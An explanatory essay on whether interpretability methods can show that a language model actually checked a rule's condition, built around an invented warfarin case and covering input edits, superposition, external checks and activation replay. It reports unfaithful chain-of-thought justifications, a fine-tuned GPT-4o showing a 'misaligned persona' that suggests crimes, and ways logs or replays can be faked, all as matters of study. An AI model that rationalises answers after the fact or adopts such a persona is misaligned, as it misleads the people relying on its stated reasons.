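# Can a transformer's hidden computation be reconstructed to show that a condition was checked?

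## What it takes to show that a condition was checked

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Organisations now give these models work governed by rules. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) mentions reviewing contracts against internal guidelines and screening job applicants against stated requirements. Such a rule makes the decision depend on a condition, a fact about the input. A model checks the condition if it works out whether the condition holds and the result affects its decision. Someone who disputes the decision may want to know whether the model did this. The answer alone rarely settles the question, because a model can give the right answer for a reason unrelated to the rule. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have developed methods that look inside the model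 for evidence of such a check.

### A rule about warfarin

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft medication advice, and its instructions contain this rule: do not recommend ibuprofen if the patient's record lists warfarin. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen taken with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. A woman of 78 with a sore knee asks for a painkiller. Her record lists warfarin, and the model advises against ibuprofen. The case is invented, but the difficulty is a general one, since at least four processes could have produced this advice:

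- The model read the medication list, found warfarin and applied the rule.
- It advises nearly everyone against ibuprofen, whatever their record contains.
- It reacted to something that often accompanies warfarin, such as the patient's age.
- It copied the advice from earlier text, for instance a nurse's note that reads "avoid ibuprofen".

Only a model that read the list and applied the rule checked the condition. The difference has no effect on this patient but will affect others. A model that bases its advice on age may recommend ibuprofen to a man of 35 who takes warfarin because he has an artificial heart valve. A model that advises everyone against ibuprofen will give the wrong advice to people who could take it safely. The clinic could also put the rule into ordinary software outside the model, which the next section covers, but in this example the model itself has to apply it.

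### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but can also be single letters or punctuation marks (Budding, 2025, *What Do Large Language Models Know?*). The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors.

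Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between token positions. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and brings in a mixture of their information according to those weights. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. Budding cites research suggesting that MLP blocks add relevant context to the vectors, such as stored facts about the thing a word names.

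Both parts add their results to a running vector at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. If *r* is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves the layer is

*r′ = r + a + m*

where *a* is the combined output of the attention heads at that position and *m* is the output of the MLP block. Every layer reads from this running vector and adds to it. The word "warfarin" may stand hundreds of tokens before the point at which the model begins its answer, and attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another within a pass. If the word affected the answer, some heads must have carried its influence forward, perhaps with stops at positions in between.

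A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The surrounding software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass. Activations are the numbers the model computes during a pass, at each layer and token position. For example, if a model has 60 layers and 8,000 numbers in each vector, a 2,000-token record produces 960 million activations in the residual stream alone before the first word of the answer, and none of them has a label such as "patient takes warfarin".

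Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access to this text can read it, but the computation inside each forward pass stays hidden unless someone records or regenerates the activations. Once the model has written "the record lists warfarin", that sentence becomes input to every later pass, so a model can carry out part of a check in writing. But the sentence may also have no effect on the advice. Earlier activations may already have made the advice all but certain, and the model may then have produced a reason to fit it. In tests of hiring models, Roy and colleagues found that decisions and stated justifications often diverged. They note that their audit compares explanations only with the visible evidence and rules, and does not establish whether an explanation matches the internal computation.

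### Following a rule and conforming to it

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before language models existed. A system conforms to a rule if its behaviour matches what the rule describes. This is a weak requirement, which Budding illustrates with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If every cat in the pictures has pointy ears and slitted pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its correct answers are not evidence for one over the other. W. V. Quine raised the same difficulty against Noam Chomsky, who held that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar they cannot state. Quine objected that many sets of rules fit the same speech, and asked what makes one of them the set that guides the speaker.

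Gareth Evans (1981), in *Reply*, looked for the answer in causes. He imagined a language of one hundred sentences, each made of one of ten names and one of ten predicates. A theory of this language could list the hundred meanings separately, or it could have one entry for each name and each predicate and derive the meanings from those. Both theories give every sentence the same meaning, but they suggest different things about a speaker. If a speaker's ability rests on a single state for each name, damage to one such state should affect all ten sentences that contain the name, whereas if it rests on a hundred separate states, one sentence can fail alone. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, says that on this view a satisfactory theory has to be sensitive to the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's dispositions.

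Martin Davies developed the proposal in 1987 into what Heal (1994) considered the best account of tacit knowledge then available. Budding uses a later version, from 1990, which mainly requires "causal systematicity": where several input-output pairs share a pattern, a common component inside the system must mediate all of them. For example, a network that completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" might route them all through one component, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. Its behaviour on those sentences would be the same either way, but intervening on the network distinguishes the two cases, because changing the common component alters every answer about the tower, while changing one memorised pair alters only that pair.

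The warfarin rule has the same structure. One record may say "warfarin 5 mg daily" and another may say "Coumadin", a brand name for the same drug. If a model follows the rule, something inside it responds to both wordings and affects the advice about ibuprofen. In a model that reacts to age instead, no such component affects the advice, even if its answers match the rule on every record anyone has tried.

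Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his requirements. In a network, the pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no identical property that could engage a common component. Budding replies that identity is too strict a demand. Transformers represent similar inputs as nearby vectors, and nearness may be enough to send them through the same mechanism. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it located the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and found that its answers to paraphrased prompts changed as well. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The experiment also tested facts that the model had stored during training, whereas the warfarin entry is new to the model and appears in its input. The method still applies, because whether a set of answers has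 a common cause is an empirical question that interventions inside the network can help answer.

### Four claims of increasing strength

People who say that a model checked something may mean quite different things. In the warfarin case, at least four claims need to be kept apart, and each requires more evidence than the one before:

1. The condition is encoded: some stated readout can recover from the activations whether the record lists warfarin.
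2. The condition is used: if that encoded value alone changes, the advice changes.
3. The value reaches the advice by a path that fits the rule, from the entry in the medication list to the recommendation about ibuprofen.
4. No rival account fits the evidence as well.

A model can encode a condition without using it. After processing a patient's record, a model will probably encode many of its details, including the patient's sex and the language of the notes, and most of these will have no bearing on painkillers. Even a model that advises everyone against ibuprofen might encode the warfarin entry. A successful readout therefore shows that the information was available at some layer and position, but not that the advice depended on it.

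A model can also use a condition through the wrong path. Suppose a warfarin entry makes the model represent the patient as frail, and the model advises frail patients against most drugs. Changing the encoded value would then change the advice, so the model does use the condition. But a record that mentioned a walking frame might have the same effect, and the model might advise against paracetamol too. The clinic's rule connects one drug with another, so a path that fits the rule has to start from warfarin in particular and affect advice about the other drug in particular.

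The claim about rivals differs from the others because it compares explanations. If an investigator finds a component that responds to warfarin entries and affects the advice, it may stand for "takes warfarin" or for "takes any drug that prevents clotting". When warfarin is the only such drug in the records, the two descriptions lead to identical predictions. A record that lists apixaban, another drug of that class, would tell them apart. Budding similarly points out that a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils separates the two rules for cats and dogs, but only if someone thinks to show it to the network.

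The level of evidence an investigator needs depends on what is in dispute. An engineer who wants to know why a model is giving odd advice may only need evidence that the model used a condition. A clinic that claims its model applied the rule also needs evidence about the path the computation took, and some reason to prefer its account to the alternatives.

### The general habit and the single run

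Each of the four claims can be about the model in general or one particular run, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. Suppose the clinic prepares 100 pairs of records that differ only in the warfarin entry, and the advice changes in 96 of them (illustrative figures). That is good evidence that the model generally checks for warfarin. But if the disputed record, unlike the test records, also contained the nurse's note, the model may have copied the note in that run. Conversely, a model that usually fails to use medication lists may have used the one in the disputed record.

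Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense belongs on the general side, since it concerns a lasting structure for processing inputs of a certain kind. A check is an event, so to show that it took place, an investigator has to show that the structure was used in the disputed run. That requires the run's input, the same model, and preferably the activations. General evidence still makes it more or less likely that the check took place, but it is weakest where the disputed record is unlike the test records, which may well be why the dispute arose. In long runs, where a model takes many actions in sequence, investigators can also restart the model from a point in the recorded transcript, as the later section on a real investigation describes.

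### Editing the input

The simplest test requires no access to the model's internals. The investigator deletes the warfarin entry from the exact input of the disputed run, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. If the model now recommends ibuprofen, its original advice depended on the entry.

One repetition is not enough, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model advises against ibuprofen in 49 of 50 runs with the entry. The entry clearly matters if that number falls to 6 of 50 without it, but made no visible difference if the number is 48. Other edits help distinguish the remaining explanations, and the table shows the expected result if one process alone produced the advice.

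| What produced the advice | Delete the warfarin entry | Change the age from 78 to 35 | Delete the nurse's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the list and applying the rule | Advice changes | No change | No change |
| Advising everyone against ibuprofen | No change | No change | No change |
| Reacting to age | No change | Advice changes | No change |
| Copying the note | No change | No change | Advice changes |

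The table is also misleading when processes operate together. If either the warfarin entry or the nurse's note would have been enough, deleting just one doesn't change the advice, and an investigator who only tests each deletion separately will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Deleting the note and then the entry shows that the advice depends on the entry once the note is gone, but not which of the two produced the advice in the original run, when both were present.

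Roy and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a larger scale. They built 210 resumes for 14 job roles, removed required qualifications from some and added preferred ones to others, and had four language models evaluate each resume 20 times. For a backend software engineer, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, while adding three preferred ones instead raised it to 81.2. Yet when the prompt asked only for a decision to shortlist or reject, the same model shortlisted every version every time. A test that edits the input therefore has to measure the decision in dispute. Where possible, it should also measure the probability of that decision, since an entry can change the probability without changing the decision.

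The same audit shows why an investigator also needs control edits, which change something that shouldn't matter. Roy and colleagues swapped surnames on otherwise identical resumes and found no statistically significant effect overall, but individual scores could still diverge sharply. With two required qualifications removed, GPT-OSS-120B gave one resume 55 under one surname and 78 under another, although both versions had scored 85 before. All four models also picked the stronger of two resumes significantly more often when it came second. If changes like these can alter a result, then a change in advice after the warfarin entry is deleted could be unrelated to warfarin. The investigator should also delete a harmless entry, such as a vitamin, and compare the effects.

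Even a careful series of edits leaves other explanations open. Deleting warfarin from a record may remove too little, because the record may still contain the blood tests that doctors use to monitor the drug, and a model could infer the drug from those. The model may also be reacting to the word "warfarin" wherever it appears, rather than to the fact that the patient takes it. It would then give the same advice to a patient who stopped taking the drug years ago, or whose mother takes it. The investigator can write records to test each of these possibilities, but can only test the ones they think of. Budding describes an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It recognised horses correctly, but by a watermark that every horse picture in the training set carried. The test pictures came from the same collection, so ordinary testing had not revealed the problem.

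This result also supports only limited conclusions about the four claims. Anything in the input that affects the answer must do so through the activations, so a change in advice proves that the activations differed in a way that affected the advice. It does not prove that they encoded "takes warfarin" in a form that a readout could recover. It also does not identify the path, because deleting the entry would change the advice whether the model had applied the rule or had inferred from the entry that the patient was frail.

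### Who asks for such evidence

Part of the demand comes from European Union law. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in operation. An amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For products under Annex I, which include medical devices according to Gibson Dunn's *EU AI Act Omnibus Agreement*, it postponed the duty to 2 August 2028. Article 86, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. A person whom such a decision affects significantly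 and, in their view, adversely can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* page gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, and the amending regulation does not list it among the articles it postpones. However, the regulation does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which leaves some doubt about Article 86's practical effect before December 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation gives a separate right to people subject to solely automated decisions. In its judgment of 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, published by BAILII, the EU Court of Justice considered a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a contract after an automated credit assessment. It held that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles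 actually applied" to her data. Neither a mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information an input edit provides. Neither the two articles nor the judgment mentions activations or requires anyone to store them or grant access to them.

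## The argument that activations leave no record of a check

Suppose the clinic recovers every activation from the disputed run and hands them all to an investigator. Some people think that even this would not help, because activations are not the kind of thing that can record a check. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. A transformer has no variable named "takes warfarin" and no branch instruction of the form "if the patient takes warfarin, do not recommend ibuprofen".
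2. It spreads information about the patient's drugs over many dimensions of its activations, and the same dimensions also carry other information.
3. Nothing in the network fixes what a pattern of activations stands for. Any label, such as "patient takes warfarin", comes from an observer.
4. A record of a check has to identify the condition and the result independently of whoever reads it.

Therefore nothing an investigator recovers afterwards can count as a record of a check. This conclusion does not seem to apply to ordinary software. A programmer who creates a field called "takes_warfarin" decides what it means before the program runs, and a log can later show that the field was true when the program refused ibuprofen.

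### Who holds versions of it

Most published critics defend only part of this argument. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against post hoc explanation in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A post hoc explanation describes a finished model that people cannot read directly, often by approximating it with a simpler model. Rudin argued that a simpler model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and that any other would be wrong about some inputs. She recommended models that people can read from the start, such as short lists of rules. Her objection is to substitutes for a whole model, so it does not apply to an investigator who measures and changes the model's own activations, although the investigator's description of them may still be wrong.

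In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network through its internal parts, has failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because it rests on a flawed assumption. They noted that Google DeepMind had just given lower priority to its leading approach, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. But a poor record at explaining whole models does not mean that nobody can tell whether a model registered one drug. Hendrycks himself co-wrote a 2023 paper, *Representation Engineering*, on reading properties such as honesty from activations.

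Three papers from 2026 propose that developers build in the auditable structure. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that reasoning "is not in the language model". They list the parts of a sound argument, such as the evidence standard for a claim and the objections that would defeat it, and find no mechanism for any of them inside a model. Yet they accept that researchers have found real structure in trained transformers, including signs of forward planning. Their narrower claim is that training does not establish that this structure is causal reasoning, and that the model does not expose it in a form anyone can check.

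Yang (2026) objects in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that post hoc tools add approximation errors and explain an output only after it exists. That delay matters to a clinic that wants to stop bad advice, but much less in a dispute about advice already given. Sun (2026) argues in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* that many systems leave control decisions, such as whether to act or ask a question, implicit in the model's text generation. This makes failures hard to inspect, but Sun does not claim that they are impossible to reconstruct.

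### A check without a variable or a branch

Transformers written as programs show the flaw in arguing from the missing variable and branch. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLP blocks can compute. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Its weights aren't trained, so whoever wrote the program knows which algorithm the network runs.

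A crude version of the clinic's rule could take four steps in a network of this kind (the numbers are illustrative):

1. At each position, the network stores a 1 if the token is "warfarin" and a 0 otherwise.
2. At the last position, an attention head gives every token equal weight and averages these numbers. If a 200-token record mentions warfarin once, the average is 1/200, or 0.005.
3. An MLP block turns any average above zero into *c* = 1, and an average of zero into *c* = 0.
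4. The final weights change the score *s* for the token "ibuprofen" to *s′ = s − 20c*.

A model converts these scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so subtracting 20 divides the odds of "ibuprofen" by *e*²⁰, about 485 million. The network checks the condition, because it computes whether the record lists warfarin and the result affects the advice. It does this without a branch instruction, using the same kinds of multiplication and addition on every record, and *c* is an unnamed number in the residual stream. The check still leaves a trace, because an investigator could read *c* in a particular run, set it from 1 to 0 and see whether ibuprofen became likely again. The check is crude, since a mention of the mother's warfarin would also trigger it.

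This example shows only that a network can check a condition without named variables or branches, and that their absence does not make the check untraceable. Trained networks may compute quite differently. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own dimensions, and its user knows from the source code what each one means.

### Three facts in two numbers

Training does not force a network to give each feature its own dimension. Researchers think many networks use superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap.

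Suppose an activation has only two numbers but has to represent three facts about a patient. Warfarin gets the vector (1, 0), diabetes gets (−0.5, 0.87) and a penicillin allergy gets (−0.5, −0.87). These vectors point 120 degrees apart, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for the facts listed in the patient's record. To read a fact, an investigator multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in that fact's vector and adds the two results.

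| The record lists | Activation | Warfarin readout | Diabetes readout | Allergy readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Warfarin and diabetes | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Diabetes and the allergy | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither number represents warfarin alone, because the first also changes when the record lists diabetes. Still, the investigator can treat any readout above 0.25 as "listed" and get the right answer for every record with at most two of the three facts. The method fails when all three are present, because their vectors cancel and leave the same activation as an empty record.

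More crowding produces another kind of error. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If five facts are represented by directions evenly spaced around a circle, and two that are not neighbours hold, each gives a readout of 0.19. The absent fact between them gives 0.62, so an investigator would report that one instead.

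Real activations have many more dimensions. Two random directions in *n* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, which is 0.011 for a vector of 8,000 numbers. If 100 unrelated facts hold at once, their combined interference with the warfarin readout is typically about 0.11, against a signal of 1. High dimension therefore makes overlapping facts easier to separate. As Yang notes, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A trained model may still lack a usable direction for warfarin, and a later section covers the probes and text decoders that can test for one.

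### Are neurons more legible than researchers thought?

Much of the evidence for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, individual units of a network that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous one in InceptionV1, an early image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that interpretation in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he now thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped contour. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

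Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing has a similar cause, which he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron learns one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A neuron's response can go up or down from its resting level, and each direction is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

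Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Those two percentages come from different models, and Cammarata used different tools to obtain them.

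Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since it may do something different in combination with others. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is more hopeful, but acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his technical companion paper had not appeared at the time of these reports.

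If he is right, information about warfarin may be less mixed up with other information than the argument assumes. Even if he is wrong, the argument fails here, because a readout can separate facts that share neurons. Nanda's point about combinations matters more to the clinic. A neuron that responds to blood thinners might push towards caution in one record and towards a dosage calculation in another, so nobody could tell from its label what it did in the disputed run.

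### The label comes from an observer

The cat and car neuron is also good evidence for the premise about labels. Cammarata's description of the neuron changed between 2020 and 2026, although the neuron itself did not. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he then revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. thezvi also quotes him as writing that polysemanticity "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". The same could be true of a claim that a neuron has only one meaning.

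Sparse autoencoders have not removed the difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model's features and got different results. A feature labelled "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. A reader's comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a pattern might instead have a precise meaning that the researcher does not recognise. For example, someone who knew little thermodynamics might see only a jumble in a direction that tracks entropy.

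But people supply the labels in ordinary software too. When a compiler turns a program into machine code, the field "takes_warfarin" becomes a memory location that holds a 0 or a 1, and someone has to consult the source code to learn what that location means. If activations couldn't count as records because they depend on an observer's label, most software records couldn't either. The difference is that a programmer chooses the label in advance and the compiler preserves its connection to the memory location, whereas someone studying a trained network proposes a label after seeing the activations and can fit it to them.

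Experiments can still show that a label chosen afterwards is wrong. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes such a test. When researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance, it also began to give harmful answers on other topics, such as suggesting bank robbery to someone who needed money. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a direction in its activations that they labelled a "misaligned persona". Pushing the activations along this direction produced more misaligned behaviour, and pushing them the other way suppressed it. The researchers chose the label, but the result could have contradicted it. The same result might also support a similar label, such as "speaks like a villain", and only further tests could distinguish the two.

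Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a more general reply in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, the fit is a fact about the model even though a person worded the explanation. But fit means little without limits on how an explanation can be mapped onto the network. Without such limits, almost any algorithm can be made to fit any network, as a later section explains.

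The premise about labels therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that activations do not document a check the way a well-designed log does. But investigators often use unlabeled evidence to establish that something happened. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's prescription, the dates, and how long her blood takes to clot can conclude that she took her warfarin. The clotting time alone doesn't identify the drug, and the doctor could be wrong, but it is still evidence. Activations can be evidence of a check in the same way, provided that someone tests the label given to them.

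### Moving the check outside the model

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, would rather not depend on such inferences. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that in October 2024 he said he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, beyond some interesting clues. He hoped instead that developers could break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret.

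The clinic could do this with a small program that searches the medication list for warfarin and writes the result to a log. The entry proves that the search ran. Whether the result affected the advice depends on what the system does with it. A program that only writes to the log has no effect on the advice. If the program adds "warfarin: found" to the model's prompt, the model may use that line or ignore it, so the original question remains. The system enforces the rule only if the program blocks every draft that recommends ibuprofen once it has found warfarin.

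Even an enforced rule may make no difference in a given run. A model that advises everyone against ibuprofen never writes a draft for the program to block, so the patient would have received the same advice without the program. A useful log therefore includes the model's draft as well as the search result. A blocked draft shows that the check changed the outcome. If no draft was blocked, the log shows that the system would have stopped the wrong advice, but not why the model gave the advice it did.

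A plain search also misses "Coumadin", or a note that the patient has been "on blood thinners since the valve operation". Language models handle such wording better, but using one to fill in the field moves the hidden computation to an earlier step. Sun's design has this limit. It separates the signals that bear on a decision from a fixed policy that maps them to an action. In one experiment, a system had to create a calendar event from a request that might lack the date, start time, duration or attendees. A language model estimated whether the information was sufficient, and the policy then either created the event or asked a question. With IBM's small Granite model, this system succeeded in every run, while a version that made the choice in a single model call succeeded in 10% of runs when all four fields were missing.

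Sun's more useful result for an investigator was a failure that could be traced through the log. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, success fell to 75% when one field was missing. The logged signals showed that the estimator had correctly identified the missing duration and the policy had correctly chosen to ask, but a separate component had then asked about the start time, which the user had already given. Sun restricted that component to the missing fields, and success rose to 100%. Sun could locate the faulty step from the log, but the log would not have explained how the language model reached its estimate.

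Chang and Chang propose a stricter rule under which a system can't make any lasting change to its state without a record. An agent can't save a memory or approve a plan until a record sets out the claim, its evidence, the tests and a verdict. In their flood rescue example, a model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but the record shows weak support, so the system delays the plan and requests a drone observation. They present the example as an illustration and leave the full evaluation to future work.

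Yang would put checkpoints inside the model's own computation. At each one, the model would have to express an intermediate result in terms that people understand, and all later steps would depend on that result. In a refund system, for instance, a company could inspect and correct the amount before the system continued. A checkpoint for "takes warfarin" would guarantee that the value was used, though an opaque neural network would still have produced it. Yang reports no experiments and acknowledges that no one has built a symbolic vocabulary as broad as a general language model's abilities.

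Enforcement already works where a computer can check the finished output. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) combined a small language model with a system that accepts a mathematical proof only if the compiler for Lean, a proof language, confirms it. The system certified proofs for 191 of 218 problems. The certificate guarantees that the proof is valid, however the model chose its steps. Medical advice has no equivalent of Lean, but a hospital can enforce single rules, such as the one about warfarin, in the same way.

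### Audits of structured reasoning

The text a model writes as it reasons is an intermediate case between hidden activations and an outside program. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a form that resembles Python code. Each step has a name from a limited vocabulary, with explicit inputs and outputs, although no computer executes it. They used medical calculations that require the model to extract values from a patient's note and apply either a set of rules or a formula from the prompt. In one of their examples, the model used the wrong measurement for one rule, skipped another and failed to check units for a third, but still gave the right result. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce this reasoning.

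The audits are short queries written by hand. One compares the number of rules the model listed with the number of steps in which it evaluated a rule. The table gives three of the results.

| Task and audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy after failing | Accuracy after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step for each rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: results added correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
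| Formulas: written arithmetic correct | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule-based tasks, answers were much less likely to be correct when a step was skipped. Leng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they prompted Claude Sonnet 3.5 to write in the same format. This doesn't prove that the skipped step caused the error, since a difficult note could produce both. On the formula tasks, nearly half the traces contained incorrect arithmetic, yet accuracy did not fall. The model may not have derived its answer from the written calculation. Rounding could also explain the result, because the audit required exact equality while the benchmark accepted answers within a tolerance.

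They also tried audits that need no handwritten query. These estimate how typical a sequence of step names is for the task and flag unusual sequences. In one version, accuracy on the formula tasks was 72% for the least typical third of traces and 97% for the most typical third. With Claude on the rule-based tasks, more typical traces were less accurate, though not significantly, so a typical sequence does not guarantee a correct answer.

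The handwritten audits apply only to the task they were designed for, and Leng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their trained approach only at a small model size. In the clinic's case, such an audit could confirm that the trace contains a step called "check_drug" with the input "warfarin" and the output "true". Because nothing executes the trace, the model's advice need not depend on that output. The investigator could change "true" to "false", let the model continue from there and see whether it now recommends ibuprofen.

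## Recovering the activations of a past run

An investigator who wants to test a label on the disputed run needs that run's activations, and usually nobody has kept them. They take up too much space. Suppose a model has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each residual stream vector, at two bytes per number (illustrative figures). One token then produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB. A run of 100,000 tokens produces about 131 GB, even without the intermediate results inside attention heads and MLP blocks. The tokens themselves fit into 400 kB at four bytes each. They are also enough to recover the rest, because a standard transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the tokens it processes. Running the same model on the recorded tokens, which is a replay, regenerates them.

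### Replaying the recorded tokens

In a replay, the investigator supplies the tokens chosen in the original run, so random sampling no longer matters. Attention heads never draw on later positions, so the activations at token 500 are the same whether the text stops there or continues. The investigator can therefore feed in the prompt and answer together and collect the activations at every position in one pass, instead of having the model produce the answer one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this mode, known as prefill, often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation does.

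For the clinic, the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the exact tokens, since the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way. They include the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the patient's record, the output of any tool such as a drug database, the chain of thought and the answer.
2. Keep the model version and the numerical settings, such as the number format, the software and the type of processor.
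3. Feed the tokens through that model and save the activations at the layers and positions of interest.
4. Compare the recomputed token probabilities with any that the software logged at the time.

For example, if the log records a probability of 0.91 for the first token of the advice against ibuprofen and the replay also gives 0.91, the replay is probably sound. A replay that gives 0.55 points to a difference from the original run, perhaps a missing system prompt.

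Without logged probabilities, the investigator can still use the tokens as a test if the random seed survives. Many systems choose the token *i* with the largest value of

*ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ*

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and *gᵢ* is noise that the software generates from the seed. The same seed gives the same noise, so any disagreement comes from the scores. When Karvonen and colleagues compared runs of three open models this way, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Their measure also distinguished a model with weights compressed to four bits from the proper one almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

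Matching activations do not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the model and save the activations, and any later replay would reproduce them. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match proof of "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation. Likewise, if someone added warfarin to the clinic's log after the dispute began, a replay of the altered log would run without error. The investigator needs evidence from the time of the run, such as logged probabilities, to detect the change.

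### Why a replay differs from the original

A replay may not reproduce every activation exactly, because computers round their results, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A forward pass adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can change from run to run.

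Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the server can thus affect the last digits of the clinic's activations. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives this explanation and rejects the one many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The forward pass normally gives identical results when the server processes an identical set of requests. Attention may also split its sums differently in prefill than in generation, so a replay in one pass can introduce further small differences.

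Larger differences can arise in mixture-of-experts models, which have many MLP blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch, so a token in the replay may pass through different weights.

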